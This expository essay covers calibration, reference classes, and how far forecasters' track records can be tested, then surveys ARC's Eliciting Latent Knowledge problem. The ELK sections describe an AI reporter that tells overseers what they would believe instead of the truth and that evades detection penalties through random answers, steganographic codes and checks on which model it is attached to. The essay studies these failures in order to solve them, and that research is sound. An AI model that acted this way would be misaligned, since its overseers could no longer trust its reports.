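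In "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman object to reliabilism with the example of Smith, who looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The process that produced her belief happened once. Only a type of process can be right most of the time, and this process belongs to many types, such as seeing, seeing in good light, and classifying trees by leaf shape. Each type has its own success rate, so the process has no definite reliability until we specify the type.

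The forecast about India raises the same question. The process behind it is both forecasting, which is 80% reliable among the statements she rated at 80%, and economic forecasting, which is 90% reliable. Choosing the narrowest type doesn't help, because that type contains only this forecast. It is 100% reliable if the statement comes true and 0% reliable if it doesn't, so we would need to know the answer before we could say how reliable it is.

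James Beebe suggested in 2004 that we should choose the broadest type whose reliability stays the same however we divide it. Wesley Salmon had earlier required the same of reference classes. This seems to be the right requirement, because if our forecaster's economic forecasts were equally reliable at every range, we could safely use 90% for India. But Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify this from finite data, because it concerns every possible way of dividing the class. Our forecaster's record also has no checked forecasts on one side of one of the most important divisions.

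### Calibration on many groups at once

We could require the forecaster to be calibrated on all the classes instead of choosing one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) out of concern for fairness. A formula can be calibrated for a large group of people yet give the same score to two recognisable subgroups with very different outcomes. A multicalibrated predictor must be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap.

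*Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) defines the multicalibration error in roughly the following way. For each group g and each probability v, take the statements in g to which the predictor gave v and compute

gap(g, v) = | Σ (v − y) |,

where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The error is the largest gap for any group and any probability. Our forecaster's 500 economic statements should have included 400 true ones but included 450, so the gap is 50. For war it is also 50, in the other direction. The two errors cancel in the record as a whole, which is why she looked perfectly calibrated. If 800 of her 1,000 statements had been about economics, with the same success rates, 86% of them would have come true.

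We can correct her forecasts by reading her 80% as 90% on economics and as 70% on war. The table shows the largest gap for each group before and after the correction.

| Group | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 50 | 0 |
| War | 50 | 0 |
| Within a year | 20 | 3 |
| More than a year ahead | 20 | 3 |
| Economics, more than a year ahead | 0 | 3 |
| Economics, 40 years ahead | 0 | 0 |

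The error drops from 50 to 3, even though the correction ignores time spans. The corrected forecasts are therefore not badly wrong on average for any group in the table. If the checked statements are a large random sample of some population, we can also expect about the same performance on new statements from that population, at least for groups that are not too small.

The zero in the last row means something different from the zeros in the first two. The corrected forecasts for economics have no gap because their errors cancel out, whereas the 40-year group has none because no forecasts in it have been checked. A second correction that is the same as ours, except that it changes her 80% to 55% for anything 40 years ahead, would have exactly the same gaps. One correction gives 90% for India and the other gives 55%, yet both count as equally well multicalibrated.

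A longer list of groups would not help with a group that has no outcomes. According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), a method that can pick up weak patterns across the chosen groups is both necessary and sufficient for learning a multicalibrated predictor. Such a method has to learn from outcomes, so it has nothing to learn from in an empty group.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic, because they are interested in predictions about large numbers of people. If two models disagree substantially about many cases, these form a reference class of their own. We can check how those cases turned out, which will show that at least one of the models is wrong and can be improved.

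Suppose one person reads the forecaster's 80% as 90% on all economic statements, and another reads it as 70% on everything more than a year ahead. They disagree about 30 statements in the record, of which the first expects 27 to be true and the second 21. 24 were true, which is halfway between and refutes neither. With 300 such statements and 240 true, both would clearly be wrong and would have to move towards 80%. Checked cases can therefore settle a disagreement if there are enough of them in the area where the two people disagree. For her 40-year statements there are none, and collecting thousands more 40-year forecasts wouldn't help, because their outcomes would be unknown too.

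### Forecasts that came due after decades

Other people's forecasts probably can't do much to fill the empty class. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts at least ten years ahead have been. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that it was hard to learn much of value from the past exercises he found. Most gave no probabilities, so their calibration couldn't be tested, and it was rarely possible to tell how hard the questions had been. Even the best-known long-range studies seem never to have included a check of their own forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, avoided many of these faults, but most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

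Some of the old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise, but there was no reliable data to check them against. A forecast from 1967 was that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser tried to check it and found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The long-range forecasts that people can check are therefore also a selected group, and tend to be about things that people still measure decades later.

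Better evidence has since come from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and that had all come due by 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for border changes, including successful secessions. The researchers counted people as experts on a subject if they worked on it professionally, which gave 15 experts on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders.

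They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a simple rule that gives every country the average rate of change for that span. The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses rates that nobody knew in advance.

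| Question | Cases in which the change happened | Average-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

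The nuclear experts did well even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. The border experts did no better than anyone else, and at 25 years they barely beat the average-rate rule. With each extra year, error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

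This is good evidence against the view that nobody can forecast world politics decades ahead. It also shows why the way we sort a record matters. Across all time spans combined, the forecasters overestimated nuclear risks by about 2 points and underestimated the chance of border changes by about 2 points. Pooling the two subjects would hide nearly all of this bias, just as our imaginary forecaster's errors on economics and war cancelled out. Accuracy also declined at such different rates in the two subjects that we can't use either rate to infer how fast it declines in economics.

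The samples were small. Only five of the 42 nuclear questions at 25 years had positive outcomes, and Pakistan and North Korea each account for two of the five because both groups had to judge them. The scale also went up in steps of 10 points, so 65% of all answers were zero. A more basic limitation is that Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters what they call "a sporting chance". They would have preferred to draw questions at random from everything that matters in such debates, but they note that nobody knows how to define that population. A random audit is therefore not possible here, even for forecasts that can eventually be checked.

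To go beyond 25 years, the researchers fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On the extended curves, the nuclear experts still beat a constant forecast of 50% after 100 years, while forecasts about borders stop beating it soon after 50 years. But a constant 50% is easy to beat when events are this rare. Predicting that no country would go nuclear scored 0.12 at 25 years. Each curve is also fitted to only three time spans, so its shape at 50 or 100 years depends mostly on the formula the researchers chose.

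Tetlock and colleagues describe a debate over such projections. Sceptics warn that past performance guarantees nothing, and optimists reply that we should give a good record no weight only if we are certain that some abrupt change has made it worthless. The optimists' argument seems right, but it shows only that the weight should be above zero. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of such a change can accept the argument and still give the record very little weight.

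In 1997 the researchers also asked for the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The nuclear experts gave lower figures than the others for 10 years (5% against 13%) and 25 years (11% against 18%). No such attack happened, so the experts have the better scores so far. But the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 years (29% against 30%) and 100 years (40% against 42%). Someone who fully trusted the experts would therefore expect almost the same risk over the next century as someone who trusted the others. The experts' lead also depends on how a single stretch of history turned out. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than everyone else, 0.85 against 0.73.

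## A forecaster that is calibrated only because it gets feedback

The restricted hypothesis is true of some algorithms. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a formula that gives a 70% chance of rain every evening is calibrated, although it contains no information specific to the next day. If its owner takes it to a town where it rains on 40% of days and never enters any weather data from there, it keeps giving 70% and is off by 30 points.

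Now suppose that the formula instead gives the share of wet days among the last 100. In the second town it again starts at 70%, but after 100 days it has fallen to about 40%. If the owner uses it for ten years in each of twenty towns with very different climates, its record will look excellent. That record doesn't show that it can cope with any climate, because in a twenty-first town, where nobody reads the rain gauge, it would keep giving the twentieth town's rate. Checking it in more towns doesn't reveal the problem, because the rain readings used to check the formula also update it.

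### What a coherent forecaster expects

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a forecaster who learns each day's weather before she forecasts the next day's. Her probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and she revises them by Bayes' theorem. Dawid proves that she must expect to be calibrated.

1. Somebody picks the days on which to test her. The rule may be almost anything, such as all Mondays, all days after a storm or all days to which she gave about 30%, but it may use only information available the evening before. (A rule that picked only days that turned out dry would make anyone look bad.)
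2. On each of these days, her error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus her forecast. By her own probabilities the expected error is zero, whatever has happened so far.
3. Her total error therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets. Over n days it typically comes to no more than √n/2, so the average error is at most about 1/(2√n). This is 1.6 points for 1,000 days and 0.16 points for 100,000.
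4. She is therefore certain that, if the testing goes on for ever, the share of wet days will converge to her average forecast.

The theorem is about her expectations, not the weather. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person is coherent and expects to be calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days.

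Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose the temperature has been above the forecaster's median estimate on 80% of days over many years. If she is coherent, she has to attribute this to bad luck, because she gave a probability of zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. He thinks she should instead revise or replace her probabilities, as she would with a faulty computer model, even though doing so would be incoherent.

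Without feedback, even a coherent forecaster may not expect to be calibrated. According to Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, if she regards a set of events as interchangeable, she then expects to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent. Suppose she knows that it rains in a certain town on either 70% or 40% of days, and thinks the two rates equally likely. Her forecast for any one day is 55%. If she never learns the weather there, she will give 55% every day, and she knows in advance that this will be 15 points too low or 15 points too high. With feedback, she would soon find out which. If 14 of the first 20 days are wet, the odds are about 40 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, and her forecast rises to 69%.

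Many statements about the economy 40 years from now depend on the same few unknowns, so they may be like the days in this town. A predictor could be perfectly coherent about them and still be badly miscalibrated on the whole group.

### Calibration on any sequence of weather

Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that it is impossible. For any coherent forecaster, he constructs a world in which the true chance of rain always differs from her forecast. For example, whenever she gives 30%, the chance is 80%.

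A simpler construction works against any deterministic method, meaning one that always gives the same forecast after the same past weather. In this construction, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Laplace's rule, for example, forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the first day is dry. The next is 1/3, so the second day is wet. The forecasts continue 2/4, 2/5, 3/6, 3/7, and the weather alternates between dry and wet. It rains every time the forecast is below 50% and never when it is exactly 50%. Anyone who knows the method can work out the whole sequence in advance, so the weather doesn't have to react to the forecasts.

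This failure depends on a sharp line between forecasts just below 50% and forecasts of 50%. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, mention deterministic methods that are calibrated in a weaker sense, which doesn't separate nearby forecasts so sharply. An earlier solution was to let the forecaster randomise. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a randomising method can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather, without any information about what produces it.

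Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove a version of this theorem by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature.

1. Fix a large number of days. Nature picks the weather, and the forecaster picks each day's forecast from 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. Her loss is her calibration error over the whole period.
2. Suppose first that Nature has to reveal its method, which may involve chance, before the forecaster chooses hers. She can then work out the true probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest 1%. Over enough days, the share of wet days will be within about a point of each forecast that she uses often.
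3. The minimax theorem of game theory applies to games like this one, in which one side's loss is the other's gain and each side has finitely many options. If a player can keep her expected loss low whenever she knows her opponent's random method, then she also has a single random method that keeps it equally low against every opponent.
4. The forecaster can use this single method without knowing anything about Nature's.

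The benefit of randomness is easiest to see near 50%. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, and the weather doesn't depend on the toss, it will rain about equally often after each forecast. It can no longer rain on all the 49% days and none of the 51% days.

The method relies on feedback, because each forecast depends on the weather so far. Without feedback, no method can guarantee calibration, because an average forecast of m is off by 1 − m if it rains every day and by m if it never rains, and at least one of these errors is 50 percentage points or more.

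Foster and Vohra report in their survey that a randomising method can even be calibrated on every subsequence of days that a computer program could pick out using past weather. If pairs of dry days alternate with pairs of wet days, the method must eventually forecast a nearly 100% chance of rain after two dry days. Like multicalibration, this works only where somebody enters the outcomes. The survey describes calibration as a guarantee that the forecasts will fit the past in hindsight, which is weaker than a guarantee that they will fit the future.

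### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass many tests besides calibration. His theorem covers any test that compares forecasts with outcomes, reaches a verdict after a finite number of days, and would very probably pass an expert who knew the true probabilities, whatever they were. If the forecaster knows the test, she can randomise her forecasts so that she passes with the same high probability on every sequence of outcomes.

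The proof uses almost the same game. If Nature reveals its method, the forecaster can announce the true probabilities, and she will very probably pass because an expert would. By the minimax theorem, she has a random method that does as well when Nature reveals nothing.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows how easy it can be to game a test. Suppose a forecaster has to give a probability for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days over ten days. She passes if she gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than a benchmark did, and the benchmark gives each sequence, say, 1 in 1,024. She picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others 1 in 1,023. She then passes unless the sequence she excluded occurs, so she has a 99.9% chance of passing without knowing anything about the weather.

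Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) note in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass some tests, but these tests have to use forecasts that are contingent on events. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can game practically any test that uses only the forecasts she actually made and the outcomes. Gaming a test may also take a great deal of computing. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which ordinary computers probably can't do efficiently.

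These theorems show that passing a test of this kind cannot by itself prove that a forecaster knows anything about the process she is forecasting. They don't show that most forecasters with good records are frauds, since few people would make the effort needed to pass without such knowledge.

### Rewarding discrimination between cases

One reply is that we should also reward discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities on wet days than on dry ones. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One discriminates by giving 100% on wet days and 0% on dry ones, while the other always gives 50%.

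The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters because it is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of days with that forecast that were wet. The refinement part measures how mixed the weather is among days with the same forecast. The first forecaster scores 0 on both parts, while the second scores 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement. The table gives the same breakdown for the two towns from the start of the section.

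| Forecasts | Share of wet days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half the days, 50% on the rest, both correct | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Always 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Foster and Hart argue that expertise shows in the refinement part of the Brier score, and that feedback can supply the calibration. One of their methods takes another person's rain forecasts and replaces each number with the share of days given that number so far that turned out wet. In the long run, the new forecasts have a Brier score no worse than the refinement part of the original score. Similarly, a doctor who can only sort patients into "worrying" and "probably fine" could become calibrated if a clerk counted how many in each group turned out to be ill. If the clerk stops counting and the doctor moves to another hospital,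 her sorting may still be useful, but the old percentages may be badly wrong.

A good score for discrimination is therefore better evidence of knowledge than calibration alone. But Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that scoring rules can compare two forecasters but can't validate either. To know whether 0.17 is a good score, we would need to know how predictable the weather is. A track record also shows discrimination only on checked questions, so good discrimination fits the restricted hypothesis as well as calibration does.

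### Restricting the theories in advance

Another reply is to limit which theories about the weather a forecaster may put forward. Suppose everyone agrees that a town has the same chance of rain every day, independently of other days, and the forecaster has to state this chance at the start. The test that Pomatto recommends compares her with an imaginary Bayesian who starts by treating all possible chances as equally probable and learns from each day's weather. She passes if she gave the weather that occurred a higher probability than the Bayesian did.

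If the true chance is 40%, an expert who says 40% will pass after 1,000 days about 99% of the time. Someone who guesses must come within about 4 points of the observed share, so someone who picks a random number between 0 and 100% will pass only about 8% of the time. The forecaster can't use the trick of excluding a single sequence, because they may state only one chance for all days.

Pomatto proves that a class of theories is testable exactly when some hypothetical Bayesian, with beliefs spread over the class, would make forecasts far from those of every theory in it. In the example, the Bayesian starts at 50% and then updates on the weather, while the forecasts of a theory with a fixed chance never change. If every theory is admissible, the condition fails because the class then includes a theory with the same forecasts as the Bayesian.

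*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) allows a much wider class. It requires that a forecaster can learn about the process from data, and that new evidence eventually makes little difference to her predictions about the distant future. She must name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict later frequencies sharply. An expert passes this test, but no method guarantees that an uninformed forecaster will pass.

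These tests work, but the restriction is a prior that gives zero probability to every excluded theory. In the example, 1,000 days of weather are evidence about days when nobody reads the gauge only because we assumed that the chance of rain is the same every day. That is reasonable for rain, which doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the gauge. For a predictor, the corresponding assumption is that it does equally well on checked and unchecked questions. Passing the test gives us no reason to believe this, because the test assumes it.

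### Language models trained to state their confidence

Developers also use feedback to calibrate language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on maths problems with known answers. The model gave an answer together with a confidence p between 0 and 1, and in one version of the training it received

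reward = c − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time on some kind of problem, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average and a confidence of 100% earns only 0.20. The reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

The researchers tested the model on 100 very hard maths problems and then, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. They also tried taking confidence from a "critic", a second network that learns during ordinary training for correct answers to predict whether an answer will earn the reward. The calibration error in the table is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

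| Source of confidence | Maths: error | Maths: accuracy | Factual: error | Factual: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model | 63 points | 29% | 82 points | 6% |
| Stated after the new training | 18 points | 40% | 46 points | 6% |
| Critic | 6 points | 39% | 67 points | 3% |

The new training nearly halved the error on factual questions, even though all its rewards came from maths. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. This is partly true, because the model also became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer to a factual question now has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time, up from 56%.

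An error of 46 points is still very large. The model was right about 6% of the time, so its average confidence must have been around 52%. A model that always stated a confidence of 6% would have had almost no calibration error and a far better Brier score (about 0.05 instead of 0.34). But its developers would have needed feedback on factual questions to choose that figure.

The critic's calibration depends even more clearly on the subject. It had by far the smallest error on maths, but on factual questions its error was about 20 points larger than that of the model's stated confidence. Anyone who used their record on maths to choose between the two would have picked the worse one for factual questions.

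A similar gap appeared within the maths solutions. In another version of the training, the model stated a confidence for each step. The data contained only final answers, so the reward depended on the product of these confidences. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be about right for a solution that is probably wrong, even if many of its steps are wrong together and 80% is too high for each. The error was 17 points for whole solutions and 31 points for steps, though the figure for steps is less certain because another model, GPT-5, judged whether they were correct. When the reward depended on the lowest confidence instead of the product, the error for steps fell to 26 points, but the error for whole solutions rose to 22.

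SimpleQA questions also have known answers, which is why the error on them could be measured. When questions can't be checked, developers can't reward a model for matching the truth or measure how closely it does. They could reward it for matching human judges' verdicts, but then it might learn to predict those verdicts. Its confidence could be perfectly calibrated for what the judges will accept and still be miscalibrated for what is true.

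## The guarded diamond: an AI that reports the truth or reports what people would believe

An AI system that learns from people's verdicts may learn to predict the verdicts instead of the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) examines this possibility through a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote it at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. A latent variable is a fact about the world that the people training or questioning a system do not observe, such as whether the diamond they see on a screen is really there. The system may have good information about such facts, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

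### Two reporters with the same record

The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for the vault's owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a video model, which Christiano and colleagues call the predictor. It takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

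Some actions lead to a video that looks good even though the diamond is missing. For example, the system might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond on its pedestal. The video model could hardly predict what the camera will show afterward without somehow representing the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a reporter, a component that reads the video model's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

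To train the reporter, people need questions whose answers they know. They can get these by letting a weak AI operate the devices, because they can then follow what happens. They write down their answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the reporter until it gives the same ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do so:

- The direct translator converts the video model's own representation of the scene into ordinary language. If the model represents what is at every point in space, for instance, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that is inside the vault or in a thief's bag.
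- The human simulator uses only the actions and the video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it past the camera | An empty pedestal | No | No |
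| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | A photograph with visible edges | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a flawless screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only for the flawless screen, and people cannot supply the right answer for that scene because it fools them. Suppose people judged all 10,000 training scenes correctly. Both reporters match all 10,000 answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The human simulator is a version of the restricted hypothesis, on which the reporter is right wherever people can tell what happened. It is also a serious rival with an ordinary mechanism, because people's beliefs produced the answers that the reporter learned from.

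A forecaster's record is evidence about someone who already exists, whereas the reporter's record is also used to train it. Since both kinds of reporter match the answers equally well, feedback on those answers can't steer training towards either one. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* suggests that the outcome will then depend on inscrutable reasons or a coin flip. The coin flip is a misleading comparison, because the argument doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely. The training algorithm may strongly favour one of them for reasons unrelated to the answers.

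Mistakes in the answers make the problem worse by favoring the human simulator. If people misjudged 50 of the 10,000 scenes, the human simulator would still match every answer, while the direct translator would match only 9,950.

Rare disagreements also matter because the system searches for plans that look good. If one plan in 10,000 would lead to a theft that people cannot detect, a system that compares a million plans would consider about 100 such plans, and a human simulator would give no warning about any of them. Auditing a few hundred random plans would probably miss the problem. Installing more cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat the new cameras too.

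### Harder training questions

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The world has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely. They set this high standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving too little time to find another.

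One proposal is to train on scenes that mislead human observers. A trusted person operates the devices, tries to fool the observers and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. Observers who think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will believe that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates these observers gives the wrong answer, unlike the direct translator.

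The breaker replies with a better simulator, which imitates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses. The simulator gets these scenes right because the operator is also human and can only exploit what a human could discover. It fails when an AI exploits something nobody knows about, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's transistors.

The builder may then give people AI assistants that do science and explain the results, so that people learn about the transistors too. But training a neural network may take far fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through science. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take far more resources to train. If the same is true of the vault, the assisted people will still lack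 some of the information the video model uses, and training may produce an AI that simulates what they would believe.

A more speculative method is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people predict the videos best, and have them adopt it. But that picture may not include familiar concepts such as "diamond". Someone who predicted the video by calculating the behaviour of fields and particles would still have to find out which of those fields and particles make up a diamond, which is what they wanted the reporter to do. Christiano and colleagues call this problem "ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of concepts that a person or system uses to describe the world.

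These methods have the same limitation as adding more subjects to the record. They rule out the human simulators that get the new questions wrong, but a simulator of someone slightly better informed always fits the larger record.

### Penalties on the human simulator

If developers cannot tell the two reporters apart by their answers, they can try to tell them apart by how they work. Training can minimise the number of wrong answers plus a penalty for some suspicious feature of the reporter. Because neither reporter gives wrong answers in training, the one with the smaller penalty will have the lower total. The penalty acts like a prior, since it favours one hypothesis independently of the evidence.

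The simplest penalty is on complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world. A direct translator seems simpler, because it needs only a kind of dictionary that connects the video model's variables with human concepts. But the dictionary may have to grow with the video model, whereas the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose that human reasoning takes 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and that the dictionary needs one parameter for every 100 in the video model. The penalty then favours the direct translator only if the video model has fewer than a billion parameters.

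A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason through a whole scene to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse inferences that the video model has already made. But looking up an answer is slow if the answer depends on a huge number of variables, and human reasoning about the training scenes may be fairly quick. Including very hard problems doesn't necessarily help, because if a scene depends on an encrypted message, for example, neither reporter can read it. Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterexample is weaker than the others, because a cleverly chosen set of training scenes might give the direct translator a large enough speed advantage.

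Developers could also penalise the reporter for relying on what people would see. The video model must compute what happens in the vault before it can compute the video. The direct translator needs only the earlier results, whereas the human simulator needs the finished video. Developers would therefore penalise the reporter according to how much computing the video model must do before the reporter can answer.

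The breaker describes a thief who first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may still steal it. A reporter that answers "Yes" as soon as it can tell what people will believe can therefore answer sooner than an honest one. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training scenes, the penalty favors the reporter that uses it.

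Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many video models. A human simulator would work with almost any of them because it needs only the video, while a direct translator works only with the model whose variables it translates. But a human simulator can escape this penalty by first checking which video model it is connected to and giving nonsensical answers if it is the wrong one. This check may be simple, because even a very large model can have a short description. A model that simulates atoms, for example, may apply the same few laws to all of them.

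Finally, people could compare answers about different scenes. If the reporter describes a theft when the screen is slightly torn, but not in an otherwise identical scene with an intact screen, it may be reporting only what people can detect. This resembles the test of asking a predictor separately about a statement and its negation, and it has the same weakness, since a reporter's answers can be consistent but false. Keeping false answers consistent across many scenes may take a lot of computing, so this check could make a penalty on computing time more effective. Christiano and colleagues argue against combining the check with the penalty, but say their argument is far from watertight.

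Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating from the video model, and nobody knows whether that is true. Rejecting every method that has a possible counterexample is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how probable the failures are, which somebody deciding whether to trust a particular reporter also needs to know. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

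### Telling apart worlds that look the same

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming all the counterexamples published so far, even if the Center had found a new one.

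Several people started from the scenes where the reporters disagree. Two worlds could produce identical camera images even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator would give the same answer in both, while the direct translator would give different ones. Developers might therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the video model's internal state changes, even if the video stays the same.

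The objection is that a reporter can vary its answers at random. Suppose 100 scenes look exactly alike, and people who saw the images would think there was a 10% chance of theft. In ten of the scenes, a thief has taken the diamond. A modified human simulator could use meaningless details of the video model's state to choose about ten scenes at random and report a theft in each. Its answers would vary as much as the direct translator's, but on average only one of the ten reported thefts would be real. It would still do well in training, because people are nearly certain about the training scenes, which leaves almost nothing to randomise. The Center gave the idea only an honourable mention because it had already published a counterexample of this type.

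A refined version did win prizes. It rewards the reporter if a second AI can use its answers for some task, such as guessing the video model's internal state. Random answers are of little use for this, but a reporter might hide a code in its answers (steganography). With ten yes-or-no questions that people cannot judge, it can send the second AI any of 1,024 messages through its pattern of answers. Requiring the answers to be consistent with one another makes such codes harder to use, but a reporter can still encode information in details that the camera leaves open, such as who tampered with it and how. The Center awarded the prizes because it regarded this last objection as a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

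Another winner, Sam Marks, suggested penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. A thief might repeat the theft, halving the time taken to put up the screen each time, from one second in the first theft to about two milliseconds in the tenth, which is too fast for the camera to record. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, and the direct translator says in both cases that the diamond has gone. The human simulator says it has gone after the ninth theft and is still there after the tenth. This abrupt change would be a useful sign if similar events always produced similar internal states in the video model. But the model might represent the world as a list of sentences, in which inserting "not" makes a tiny change to the state and a huge change to what it represents. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

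Other prize-winners proposed training a reporter for a very simple video model and updating it as the model grows. The Center connects this with a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers, that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because that takes only small adjustments. The objection is that the growing model may at some point start making predictions in a completely new way. The direct translator would then have to learn a whole new translation, and simulating people may be the smaller adjustment.

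*ELK Proposal* describes a design in which honest reporting would help the AI with its own task. The AI has to do part of its thinking through a simulated person, so it seems to gain by giving that person an accurate account of the scene. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger found a counterexample, in which the AI could instead show the simulated person what some imaginary extra cameras would record. These videos are just as helpful on the training scenes, but they would be misleading if a thief had done something that would also fool the extra cameras. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90% probability that every simple design has a counterexample.

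### Honest answers and true answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It uses a causal influence diagram, a network in which arrows connect causes to effects and special nodes stand for the AI's decision and its score. A variable is observable for somebody if they have direct access to it when they make their decision, and latent for them otherwise.

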